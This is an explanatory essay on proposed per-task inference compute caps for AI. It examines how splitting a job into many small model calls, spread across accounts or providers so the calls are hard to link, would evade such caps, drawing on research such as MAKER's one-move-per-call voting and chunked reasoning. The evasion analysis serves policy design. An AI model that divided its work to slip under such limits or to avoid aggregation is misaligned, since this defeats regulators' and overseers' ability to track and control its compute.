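# Splitting work across many small AI calls to stay under per-task compute caps

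## What a per-task compute cap counts and how splitting gets under it

A per-task compute cap limits the computing an AI system may use on one task, or sets a level above which legal duties begin. No law yet contains one. The idea comes up because AI systems now do much better on hard problems when they use more computing while working on them, but governments' compute thresholds so far count only the computing used to build the system. Splitting is the obvious way around a cap. A user or program divides a large task into many pieces that each stay under the limit, sends them off separately, perhaps through several accounts or companies, and combines the answers.

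### Tokens, calls and compute

A language model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set during training, a very long computation on thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or work on a job, and inference compute is the computing this takes. Engineers measure it in tokens or FLOP. A token is a piece of text, roughly a short word or part of a word, that the model reads or writes. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. A model performs roughly two FLOP per active parameter for every token. Active parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token, which in many current models is only some of them.

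A call is one request to a model and the answer it returns. Customers make calls through an account with a provider, the company that runs the model and bills for the tokens. For long jobs, they usually use an orchestrator, which is software that divides the job, sends the parts to models and combines the answers, so that nobody has to type each request. One orchestrator can use many accounts, and several providers at once.

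More inference compute usually gives better results because the model can take more steps, check its work, and start again after a mistake. For 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks, *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the fewest tokens any AI agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that would take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours.

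In an earlier analysis of cyber tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. The gains from a larger budget, and therefore the effect of a cap, also depend heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far larger budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, though they used only twelve problems and the models varied widely. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

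### A task of 100 million tokens

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose a task needs 100 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters. The compute is then

10^8 tokens × 10^11 parameters × 2 FLOP = 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

This is large but realistic. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

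Suppose the law caps each task at 1 million tokens, which on AISI's figures is probably less than an hour of skilled human work. The task needs 100 million tokens, so the user splits it. Splitting takes extra compute, because each piece needs some of the same background, and the results have to be passed between pieces and checked. If this splitting overhead is 30%, the job grows to 130 million tokens, or 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the user runs it as 130 calls of 1 million tokens each. None is above the cap. If the overhead were 200%, there would be 300 calls, and still none above the cap. A larger overhead increases the compute needed to evade the cap, but however large it is, the cap still doesn't stop the task.

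The example simplifies real practice by treating each piece as a single call. The smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, their software replaced the older part with a summary and the run continued, in some tests for up to 30 million tokens. So a long AI job already consists of many calls, even when there is no cap to evade. A rule that compared each call with the limit separately would hardly ever apply. Any workable cap needs an aggregation rule, a rule for which calls to add together before comparing the total with the limit.

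Compute use is easiest to count for a single call. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the inference stage, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter tokens request by request. Their records can list separately the tokens a model reads, the tokens it writes, and the hidden "reasoning" tokens it produces before answering. The drafters of a cap would still have to choose which of these to count. If only written tokens counted, the background repeated in 130 calls would not count toward the limit.

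### Current thresholds count training

The compute thresholds now in law apply to training. Ansari compares three regimes, none of which attaches any obligation to inference. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The United Kingdom's non-statutory approach uses comparable figures.

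That comparison leaves out the American states, which have legislated the most. California came first. Its law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York uses the same figure after its 2026 amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois followed in July 2026. The bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as part of the total, but does not list running the finished model.

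Federal policy has not filled the gap. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that a recent Trump administration order on frontier models gives no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency. A draft bill that circulated in Congress in October again sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a limit on inference, but no legislature has taken it up.

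The 100-million-token task uses 1/500,000 of the compute in the EU's training threshold, so a regulator would not notice it even if inference were added to the training total.

Researchers disagree about whether this omission matters. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that it could matter a great deal, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it had 10,000 times more inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, is less worried. In benchmark data from successive half-years, scores stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training did better at any inference budget. On one set of graduate-level science questions, models needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models with ten times the training compute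 reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although the post gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.

Ord also expects plateaus, so the two positions are closer than they look. The remaining difference is probably due largely to the kind of task. Several of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks are sets of exam-style questions, on which a model runs out of useful things to do fairly soon. On long simulated cyberattacks, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and no plateau. A per-task cap would matter most for long jobs like these.

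*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests rating a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training and inference compute. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. These are partial measures, because they concern how to judge a model and don't limit how much compute a customer may use on a task.

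### Three ways to divide a task

The simplest way to split the work is to make independent attempts at the same question. Each call gets the whole problem, without seeing the other attempts, and the user keeps the best answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 2% and 130 attempts, that is about 93%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and more attempts help only if a single call has some chance of solving the problem. Someone also has to recognise the right answer among the 130.

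McFadyen and colleagues tested this division by comparing one long run with ten shorter ones on the same total budget. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them succeeded. Splitting raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten runs than with one.

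Their results also indicate how much compute each attempt needs before splitting beats a single long run. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, or some 22,000 per attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, they did so only at a total of between 23 million and 30 million tokens, or 2.3 to 3 million per attempt. A cap of 1 million tokens would leave plenty of room for the exam attempts but would probably make the software attempts too short for splitting to help, at least with this method.

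A second way is a chain, in which each call continues the work of the last. Each call passes the next a handoff, such as a summary, a half-written program or a list of things already tried. The summaries in McFadyen and colleagues' long runs are handoffs, and they show that work can continue across many of them. But in the programming and mathematics tests the model also kept its working environment, so files and partial results survived even if a summary left something out. Somebody who used a new account or provider for each call would have to transfer those files and results too. A chain is also slow, because each call has to wait for the previous one to finish.

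The third way is a tree of subtasks. An orchestrator breaks the job into different parts, perhaps divides those further, gives each to a separate call and assembles the results. Parts that do not depend on each other can run at the same time. This suits work that divides easily, such as a survey of 130 companies. It suits a single hard proof much less, unless someone can find the intermediate steps in advance, which may be most of the difficulty. Real systems mix the three, for instance by making several attempts at each part of a tree.

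Each of these methods raises two separate questions. The first is how much capability it recovers, meaning the share of the undivided run's performance that the split version keeps. The second is whether anyone can link the calls and add up their compute. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Anyone who holds all the records can easily match a hundred and thirty copies of the same question, however well or badly the copies work, but the parts of a tree may look like unrelated tasks. A cap fails only if the work survives division and nobody links the calls.

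### Osogami's objections

Some of these difficulties were described before anyone had drafted a cap. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, Osogami (2025) argues that inference compute is an insufficient basis for regulating advanced agents, partly because inference costs differ drastically between models and FLOP are hard to measure in practice. The relation between inference compute and performance was also far less settled than the one for training compute. That point is somewhat weaker now that AISI and others have begun charting the relation, although the gap between FrontierMath and HealthBench shows that no single curve fits every task.

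A more basic objection is that several parties can run inference in parallel. Osogami's example is an agent that searches for a plan by partly random sampling. Several organisations may run the same agent on the same problem, together or separately, possibly without knowing of each other. As more of them run it, it becomes more likely that one finds the best solution, but also that one finds a loophole and "solves" the problem in a way that violates a critical constraint. Each organisation can stay under its own limit throughout. If they never agreed to work together, nobody has split a task, so a ban on deliberate splitting would not apply to them.

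A single run also has no clear boundary. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, and a different agent can retrieve them later without knowing where they came from. Suppose the user in the example saves the findings of the first 130 calls and asks a follow-up question a month later. If the count restarts at zero, users can stay under the cap by saving results and waiting. If the count carries over, the regulator has to trace every reused result back to the compute that produced it, and there is no obvious place to stop, because any document a model reads may have come from earlier inference.

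Osogami's last objection is that agents that keep learning make it hard to separate inference from training. Once an agent has found a good sequence of steps through a long search, it can fine-tune its model to produce the whole sequence at once, and the same ability then takes very little inference compute.

Osogami prefers to limit how many actions an agent may take before a human steps in. The proposal counts the actions of cooperating agents jointly, but Osogami concedes having no solution for agents that collaborate implicitly by chance. Any rule that measures an amount of work, whether in FLOP, tokens or actions, must still define whose work and which work count toward the total.

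### Which calls to add together

There are three candidate rules. A per-account rule adds up everything one customer account uses, much as providers' existing quotas do, but 130 accounts making one call each would stay under it. A per-goal rule adds up all the calls made for one purpose, regardless of user or provider, so it would count all 130 million tokens if someone could establish that the calls belonged together. A time-window rule adds up use over a fixed period, such as a day or 30 days, so a user trying to stay under it would have to spread the calls over months as well as divide the work.

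## A million-step puzzle solved one step per call

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme demonstration that a task can be split into small pieces and still be completed correctly. MAKER, a system built by researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, solved a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves without an error. Each move had its own calls to a small model, and no call wrote more than about 2,000 tokens.

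### Why one long run fails

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

Language models do badly when they have to write out all the moves in one answer. Apple researchers tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking*. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the reasoning models they tested failed completely beyond about eight disks, even when they had tokens left. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), accuracy collapsed as the number of moves in the output grew, even though the prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing each move in a ten-disk puzzle.

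Compounding errors explain much of why models fail at long puzzles. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets s moves right in a row with probability p^s. At p = 0.99, that is 37% for a hundred moves, about 0.004% for a thousand, and around 10^−4577 for the twenty-disk puzzle. A long answer probably does worse than that, because models become less reliable as the record of their own earlier moves grows.

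### One move, several votes

In MAKER, each call makes a single move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The call returns its move and the new position, which are the only information passed to the next call.

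Any of the million calls could fail, so dividing the work would not be enough on its own. MAKER therefore requests several answers for every move and keeps going until one answer leads every other by k votes.

It also discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again. Answers under about 700 tokens were wrong roughly once in a thousand times, and longer ones about once in ten. In one long answer, the model treated a covered disk as free to move, found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Repairing the format of such an answer would mean counting a vote based on confused reasoning.

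The chance that a vote picks the right move has a simple formula. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then reaches a lead of k first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, the ratio (1 − p)/p is 1/99. A lead of k = 2 gives one wrong decision in 9,802, or about 107 over the whole puzzle, so there is almost no chance of finishing without an error. With k = 3, the error rate is one in 970,300, which gives about 1.08 expected errors in 1,048,575 moves and a 34% chance of finishing without any. With k = 4, the error rate falls to one in 96 million, and the chance of finishing without an error rises to 99%.

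The average number of votes per move is roughly k/(2p − 1), so about 3.06 for k = 3 and 4.08 for k = 4. Raising k from 3 to 4 therefore takes a third more computing, and it raises the chance of success from one in three to near certainty. For a 95% chance of success at the same p, a thousand moves need a lead of k = 3, a million need 4 and a billion need 6. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total computing grows as s × ln s, only a little faster than the number of steps.

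### Models, calls and cost

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They used these error rates to project the lead and the cost needed for a 95% chance of solving all twenty disks. The table gives some of their estimates.

| Model | Wrong moves | Lead needed (k) | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
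| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | none suffices | – |

Price per token is a poor guide to total cost. Tokens from gpt-4.1-nano cost a quarter as much as those from gpt-4.1-mini, but the nano model makes so many mistakes that the whole job would cost twelve times more. A reasoning model, o3-mini, was barely more accurate than the non-reasoning gpt-4.1-mini. The cheapest choice was gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without a provider counting tokens. The team used gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one hosting the open model.

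With k = 3, every move needs at least three answers, so the run took at least 3.1 million calls. At the measured average of 538 tokens per answer, those calls produced about 1.7 billion tokens, not counting the prompts. Nearly all the moves were settled after the first three answers, but one took 18 rounds.

The whole job uses about 1,700 times the cap of 1 million tokens per task in the earlier example, but a typical answer uses only about 0.05% of that cap. Lowering the cap wouldn't help much. It would have to fall to a couple of thousand tokens to affect these calls, and a cap that low would also affect people asking a chatbot for help with a letter.

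Splitting adds a large proportional overhead, since voting alone triples the computing and every call must process the same rules again, but there is no successful undivided run to compare it with. A single run of the same model would practically never solve the puzzle, so recovered capability here is far above 100%.

Larger pieces would have cost more. If each call makes m moves, two answers support each other only when all m moves match, so the cost rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1). At p = 0.99 and a fixed lead, that factor is 1.09 for ten moves per call, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand. Saving money would therefore be reason enough to keep each call far below the compute cap.

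Time is a more serious constraint because the moves must run in sequence. The votes on each move can run in parallel, but at five seconds a move, a million moves take about two months.

### The plan came with the puzzle

All of this depended on a plan the researchers supplied. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and strategies) from execution (carrying them out), and set out to test only execution. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. They chose this puzzle because it has a million dependent steps, each with a known right answer.

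The jobs that a cap would presumably target are harder to split this way. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, each step depends on what the last one turned up, so nobody can list the steps in advance. Each call also has to pass much more information to the next. The position of twenty disks fits on one line, while a half-finished intrusion or software project consists of files, passwords, partial findings and a record of what didn't work. Leaving out too much of this may cause the next call to repeat old mistakes, but including all of it means the call is no longer small.

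Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the system divides the task itself. Some calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and other calls vote on the proposals. The system repeats this on each part until the parts are simple enough or it reaches a depth limit. Further calls solve these parts, and the system combines the answers level by level, choosing each one by vote. In multiplication tests with gpt-4.1-mini, the system with enough votes solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, well above a single call in both cases.

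This is encouraging for the method but weak evidence about open-ended work. The model's training data surely includes many explanations of how to break up a long multiplication, but there are none for a new proof. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this finely, or would take too much computing to divide.

### Votes need matching answers

MAKER counts votes by checking whether two answers are identical. This works for a disk move, but two correct computer programs can differ in almost every line, so five correct programs may get one vote each. *DIANOIA* (2026), which proposes a different way to combine several agents' answers, found that voting among five answers added only 2.0 percentage points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

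One remedy is to have another model judge which answers mean the same thing. A better one, where available, is to replace the vote with a check. Aksu (2026) shows in *Odds Law* that if a check accepts right answers with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by β/α. Suppose a model solves a problem only 20% of the time, and a test accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Acceptance raises the odds from 0.25 to 4.75, so an accepted answer is right about 83% of the time. Getting one accepted takes a little over four tries on average. Voting on a two-way choice with the same 20% success rate would settle on the wrong answer nearly every time.

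So splitting work into tiny steps should carry over best to tasks with a reliable checker. Formal mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof checker rejects false steps. Software is less certain. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* that code can pass a fixed set of tests and still be wrong, and their theory of when networks of agents succeed does not cover such confident errors. A business strategy or a persuasive essay may have no good check at all, and then splitting the work this finely loses its main benefit.

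### A shorter puzzle that defeated the method

The voting formula also assumes that errors on a given move are independent and that every move has the same p. For the Towers of Hanoi this was nearly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong twice. At an error rate of 0.22%, though, independent errors would produce a repeat in only about one in twenty tests of that size, so the test could easily have missed a few unusually error-prone moves in a million.

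The full run did produce some shared errors. On the move that took 18 rounds, several answers made the same mistake of treating a peg's bottom disk as its top one. Discarding long and malformed answers reduced these errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may have been critical to the result.

If a move is hard enough, voting makes a wrong choice more likely. Suppose the model is right only 40% of the time on one move and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The formula gives a 23% chance of choosing correctly with k = 3, and less than 2% with k = 10. One such move among a million ruins the run. More generally, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when voters share a component of judgment, some error remains in a majority vote however many voters there are. Aksu finds that this happens exactly when the shared component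 can push the voters' chance of being right below 50%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found moves like this in another puzzle. Checkers Jumping has n red and n blue pieces in a row with one empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 for n = 13. The twenty-disk Hanoi takes more than 5,000 times as many. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, gave each move its own call and used MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13.

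Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually in the same way. It lost count of a long row of identical pieces and wrote down a board one piece short. The test did not include MAKER's rule for discarding suspicious answers. Pushkin and Abbé doubt the rule would catch errors the model makes confidently, though a simple format check could reject an answer with a missing piece. They also suggest that numbering the pieces might help, but did not test this.

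They tested letting some calls look further ahead. Their system, LEAD, collects several answers for the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, it asks for eight moves at once, from both the current position and the previous one, and discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made. It then uses the remaining sequences to vote on the next move. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13. This used about 7 million tokens per puzzle, compared with 1.5 million for plain voting, but each call still covered at most eight moves and would fit easily under a cap of 1 million tokens.

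The smallest piece is not always the best one. With GPT-5.2 on larger boards, letting each call make as many moves as it could before handing over worked better than one move per call without voting. MAKER's cost formula doesn't account for this because it treats every move as equally likely to be wrong. This hardly matters for staying under a cap, since a call can make many moves before it reaches a million tokens.

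Pushkin and Abbé also found that the hard moves were largely different from model to model. They suggest combining several models, so that one can get past a move where another is stuck. They haven't tried it, but if it works, spreading a task over several providers would make the answers more accurate and the calls harder to add up.

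## One long line of reasoning compared with many short ones

MAKER could give every move its own call because it was given a strategy for the puzzle. Most hard problems don't come with a strategy, but a user who doesn't know how to divide a problem can still send all of it many times, in separate attempts that each stay under the cap. This works better than one long attempt on some problems but hardly works at all on others, where the user has to make the calls build on each other.

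### Many independent attempts

Repeated attempts can pay off even on a problem the model almost never solves. With a success rate p of 0.001 per attempt and n = 1,000 attempts, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for at least one success gives

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If each short attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one right answer, and 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance. At a million tokens each, 3,000 attempts use 3 billion tokens in total, but no single call exceeds a cap of 1 million.

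The user still has to find the right answer among the thousand. A proof checker or a good set of software tests can do this with little compute. Without one, an answer picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt.

Without a checker, the usual method is to take a majority vote, but the most common answer may be wrong. Suppose 30% of attempts reach the right answer, 40% make the same mistake, and the rest are spread over many other answers. A vote among 100 attempts is then right only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, and a vote among 1,000 is almost never right. If only 15% of attempts made that mistake, either vote would nearly always be right. Voting fails at p = 0.001 because the right answer appears about once in 1,000 attempts, and any mistake that appears twice beats it.

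A cap can also lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because a shorter attempt allows less reasoning. If p falls from 10% to 0.1%, the user needs about a hundred times as many attempts to have the same chance of at least one success. If p falls to zero, more attempts won't help.

### Problems where short attempts fail

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) designed a task that shows this in an extreme form. The model gets a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to say which destination is connected to the start. The network consists of two identical, separate pieces, so a destination's surroundings don't reveal the answer. The model has to trace a route to do better than guessing, which is right half the time.

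The first proof uses a limit on transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps before it writes the next token. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more, because each token can build on the ones before. If the length of the reasoning can grow as a fixed power of the network's size, a transformer can carry out a standard search and always find the answer. If the length stays fixed, the computation stays shallow, meaning that the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the network. Taking a majority vote over many such computations is still shallow. Under a common conjecture in complexity theory, no computation that shallow can solve the problem, so the vote does barely better than a coin toss unless the number of voters grows faster than any power of the network's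 size.

This covers only reasoning of fixed length. For longer reasoning, Mirtaheri and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step looks up the neighbours of a point that the search has already reached. They apply it to a row of d junctions, where a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links join each junction to the next. Nothing shows in advance which route is shorter, so the search picks one at random and follows about 1.5l links per stage on average. A budget a little over 2ld is nearly always enough. With a budget clearly below 1.5ld, the search must pick the short route unusually often to succeed. The chance of that shrinks exponentially as the row gets longer, so the number of votes needed to make up for it grows exponentially. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that real transformers behave like this model.

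Their experiments fit it well, though. They trained small four-layer models on networks of this type, with some dead ends added. A model that had learned to write only the shortest route behaved as if it guessed at every junction. Its chance of finding a valid route was about 1 in 48 on networks of depth three and 1 in 768 at depth five. Software can check each route against the list of links, so the success rate over repeated attempts followed the formula for at least one success. At those rates, reaching a 95% chance of at least one valid route takes about 142 attempts at depth three and 2,300 at depth five. A model trained to write out its whole search, including wrong turns, solved the depth-five networks every time in a single chain of reasoning.

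Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on a smaller network. They needed roughly a thousand tokens of reasoning to do better than chance, partly because they began by describing their approach. With fewer tokens, adding votes did little. But a thousand tokens is 0.1% of a 1-million-token cap. The experiment shows what happens when each attempt gets fewer tokens than the problem needs, but not which real jobs need more than a million tokens of connected reasoning.

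Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, compared voting with step-by-step reasoning on a task that requires keeping a running total. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 words. Every turn names some of the words, and the model adds their values to the total. In one test, with two words per turn, Google's Gemma3 12B either reasoned step by step or gave many immediate answers and took a majority vote. Both methods used the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly and did much worse than step-by-step reasoning.

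Models that answered without reasoning first usually couldn't do even two additions in a turn, so there were few right answers to vote for. This test was harsher on voting than a compute cap would be, because the voters did no reasoning. Sinha and colleagues note that voting has been highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning.

### Problems where short attempts do better

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested three small reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, a vote over several separate attempts was around 22% more accurate than one extended attempt. On GSM-8K, a set of grade-school problems, the smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Extending its reasoning to about 16,000 tokens lowered its accuracy to 70.3%,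 while spending the same budget on separate attempts raised it by 10.1%.

The long attempts in this study were artificial, because whenever the model was about to stop, the software blocked it and inserted the word "Wait". Forcing a model to spend 16,000 tokens on a problem it can solve in 385 mostly measures the effect of continuing after it has finished.

Attempts that end naturally give better evidence. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 answers to each question from each of four open reasoning models. They compared the answer with the shortest reasoning to the one with the longest and to a random one. The table gives averages over three sets of competition mathematics problems.

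| Model | Shortest of 20 | Random | Longest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% (7,083 tokens) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| R1-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| R1-670B | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

This suggests saving compute by starting several attempts in parallel, stopping them all when the first few finish, and voting among those few. Voting among the first three to finish beat ordinary majority voting at every compute budget. Taking only the first answer sometimes matched ordinary voting with 40% less reasoning.

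Long attempts at a given question contained more backtracking, so they had probably often gone wrong early. Picking the shortest attempts selects the ones that went well, but cutting attempts short wouldn't necessarily improve them. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions still needed longer reasoning.

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Whether one long attempt works better than many short ones depends on how many steps of a problem rely on earlier steps, and whether a single attempt has room for all of them. A competition problem has a limited number of such steps, and ten or twenty thousand tokens are usually enough for them. After that, extra tokens go into rechecking or digressing, and a fresh attempt has a better chance of avoiding an early mistake. On the network task and the running total, an attempt that is too short leaves out necessary steps, and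 more attempts of the same length don't supply them.

A cap should therefore be compared with the longest run of dependent steps in the task. Even the longest attempts in the table averaged under 25,000 tokens, so a cap of 1 million tokens leaves room for dozens of complete attempts at any of these problems before anyone would need to split the work. By contrast, no model completed AISI's simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A thousand independent attempts at it of a million tokens each would probably all stop in the early stages.

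### Short calls that continue one another

The main weakness in treating these results as support for a cap is that short calls need not be independent. Mirtaheri and colleagues compare one long chain with short chains that have no access to each other's work. If the user passes the earlier work to each new call, the calls in effect form one long chain cut into pieces, and neither proof rules that out.

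In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared linked and independent calls on five open models, using two years of the AIME, a mathematics contest, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model got three, six or nine calls of up to 4,096 tokens. Each linked call received the reasoning so far, with instructions to review it and continue. For the independent calls, a vote among their answers decided the result. The linked calls were more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on the 2025 contest, where six linked calls scored 76.7% and six independent ones 30.0%. The gap was often small on the science questions, where GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 72.7% with six linked calls and 71.2% with independent ones.

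Each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and several of the 43 wins are by only one or two problems. The biggest gaps probably arose because calls limited to 4,096 tokens often ended before reaching an answer, and a linked call could pick up where the last one stopped. In Hassid and colleagues' tests, which used different models, even the shortest attempts at the 2025 problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens. If this explanation is right, a tight limit per call seriously harms independent attempts and harms linked ones much less.

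When each call receives all the reasoning from earlier calls, the total number of tokens read grows faster than the number written. Six calls of up to 4,096 tokens each write up to 24,576 tokens and read up to 61,440 tokens of earlier reasoning. If the cap counted tokens read as well as tokens written, the earlier reasoning alone would exceed it on a long enough job.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, solve this by throwing most of the record away. Their method, Delethink, works like this:

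1. The model receives the question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software builds a new prompt from the question, the first hundred tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, word for word. It deletes the rest.
3. The model continues from this prompt for up to 4,000 more tokens.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps until the model gives an answer or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

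Five rounds allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, though the model never has much more than 8,000 tokens in its context at once. The title refers to Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state.

Aghajohari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason this way, rewarding it whenever its final answer to a mathematics problem was right. The model could keep only the end of each chunk, so the reward encouraged it to write there whatever it would need next. They trained a second copy in the ordinary way, with a single chain of up to 24,000 tokens.

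The chunked model scored higher than the ordinary one on three mathematics contests, and matched or slightly beat it on science questions and programming. A copy trained with only 8,000 tokens in total did 5.5% worse than the chunked model, so the later chunks contributed. When both models got more tokens than in training, the ordinary one soon stopped improving, while the chunked one kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. The chunked model needed as many as 140,000 tokens, or about 34 rounds, to solve some contest problems.

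In a 24,000-token run, the model rereads 16,000 tokens of carryover, and in very long runs it rereads nearly as many tokens as it writes, so the splitting overhead approaches 100% when counted in tokens. But the rule of two FLOP per parameter per token leaves out attention, the part of the network that compares each new token with all the earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the square of the length in one unbroken chain, but only in proportion to the length when the chain is split into chunks. For this small model, chunking could be slower below about 32,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it used 17 times fewer FLOP than a single chain.

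Attention is a smaller share of the compute in larger models, so splitting would probably start to save compute only at longer lengths. Still, a user might split a long job just to save money. The choice of unit for a cap also matters, because the same split can use more tokens but fewer FLOP.

### Models without special training

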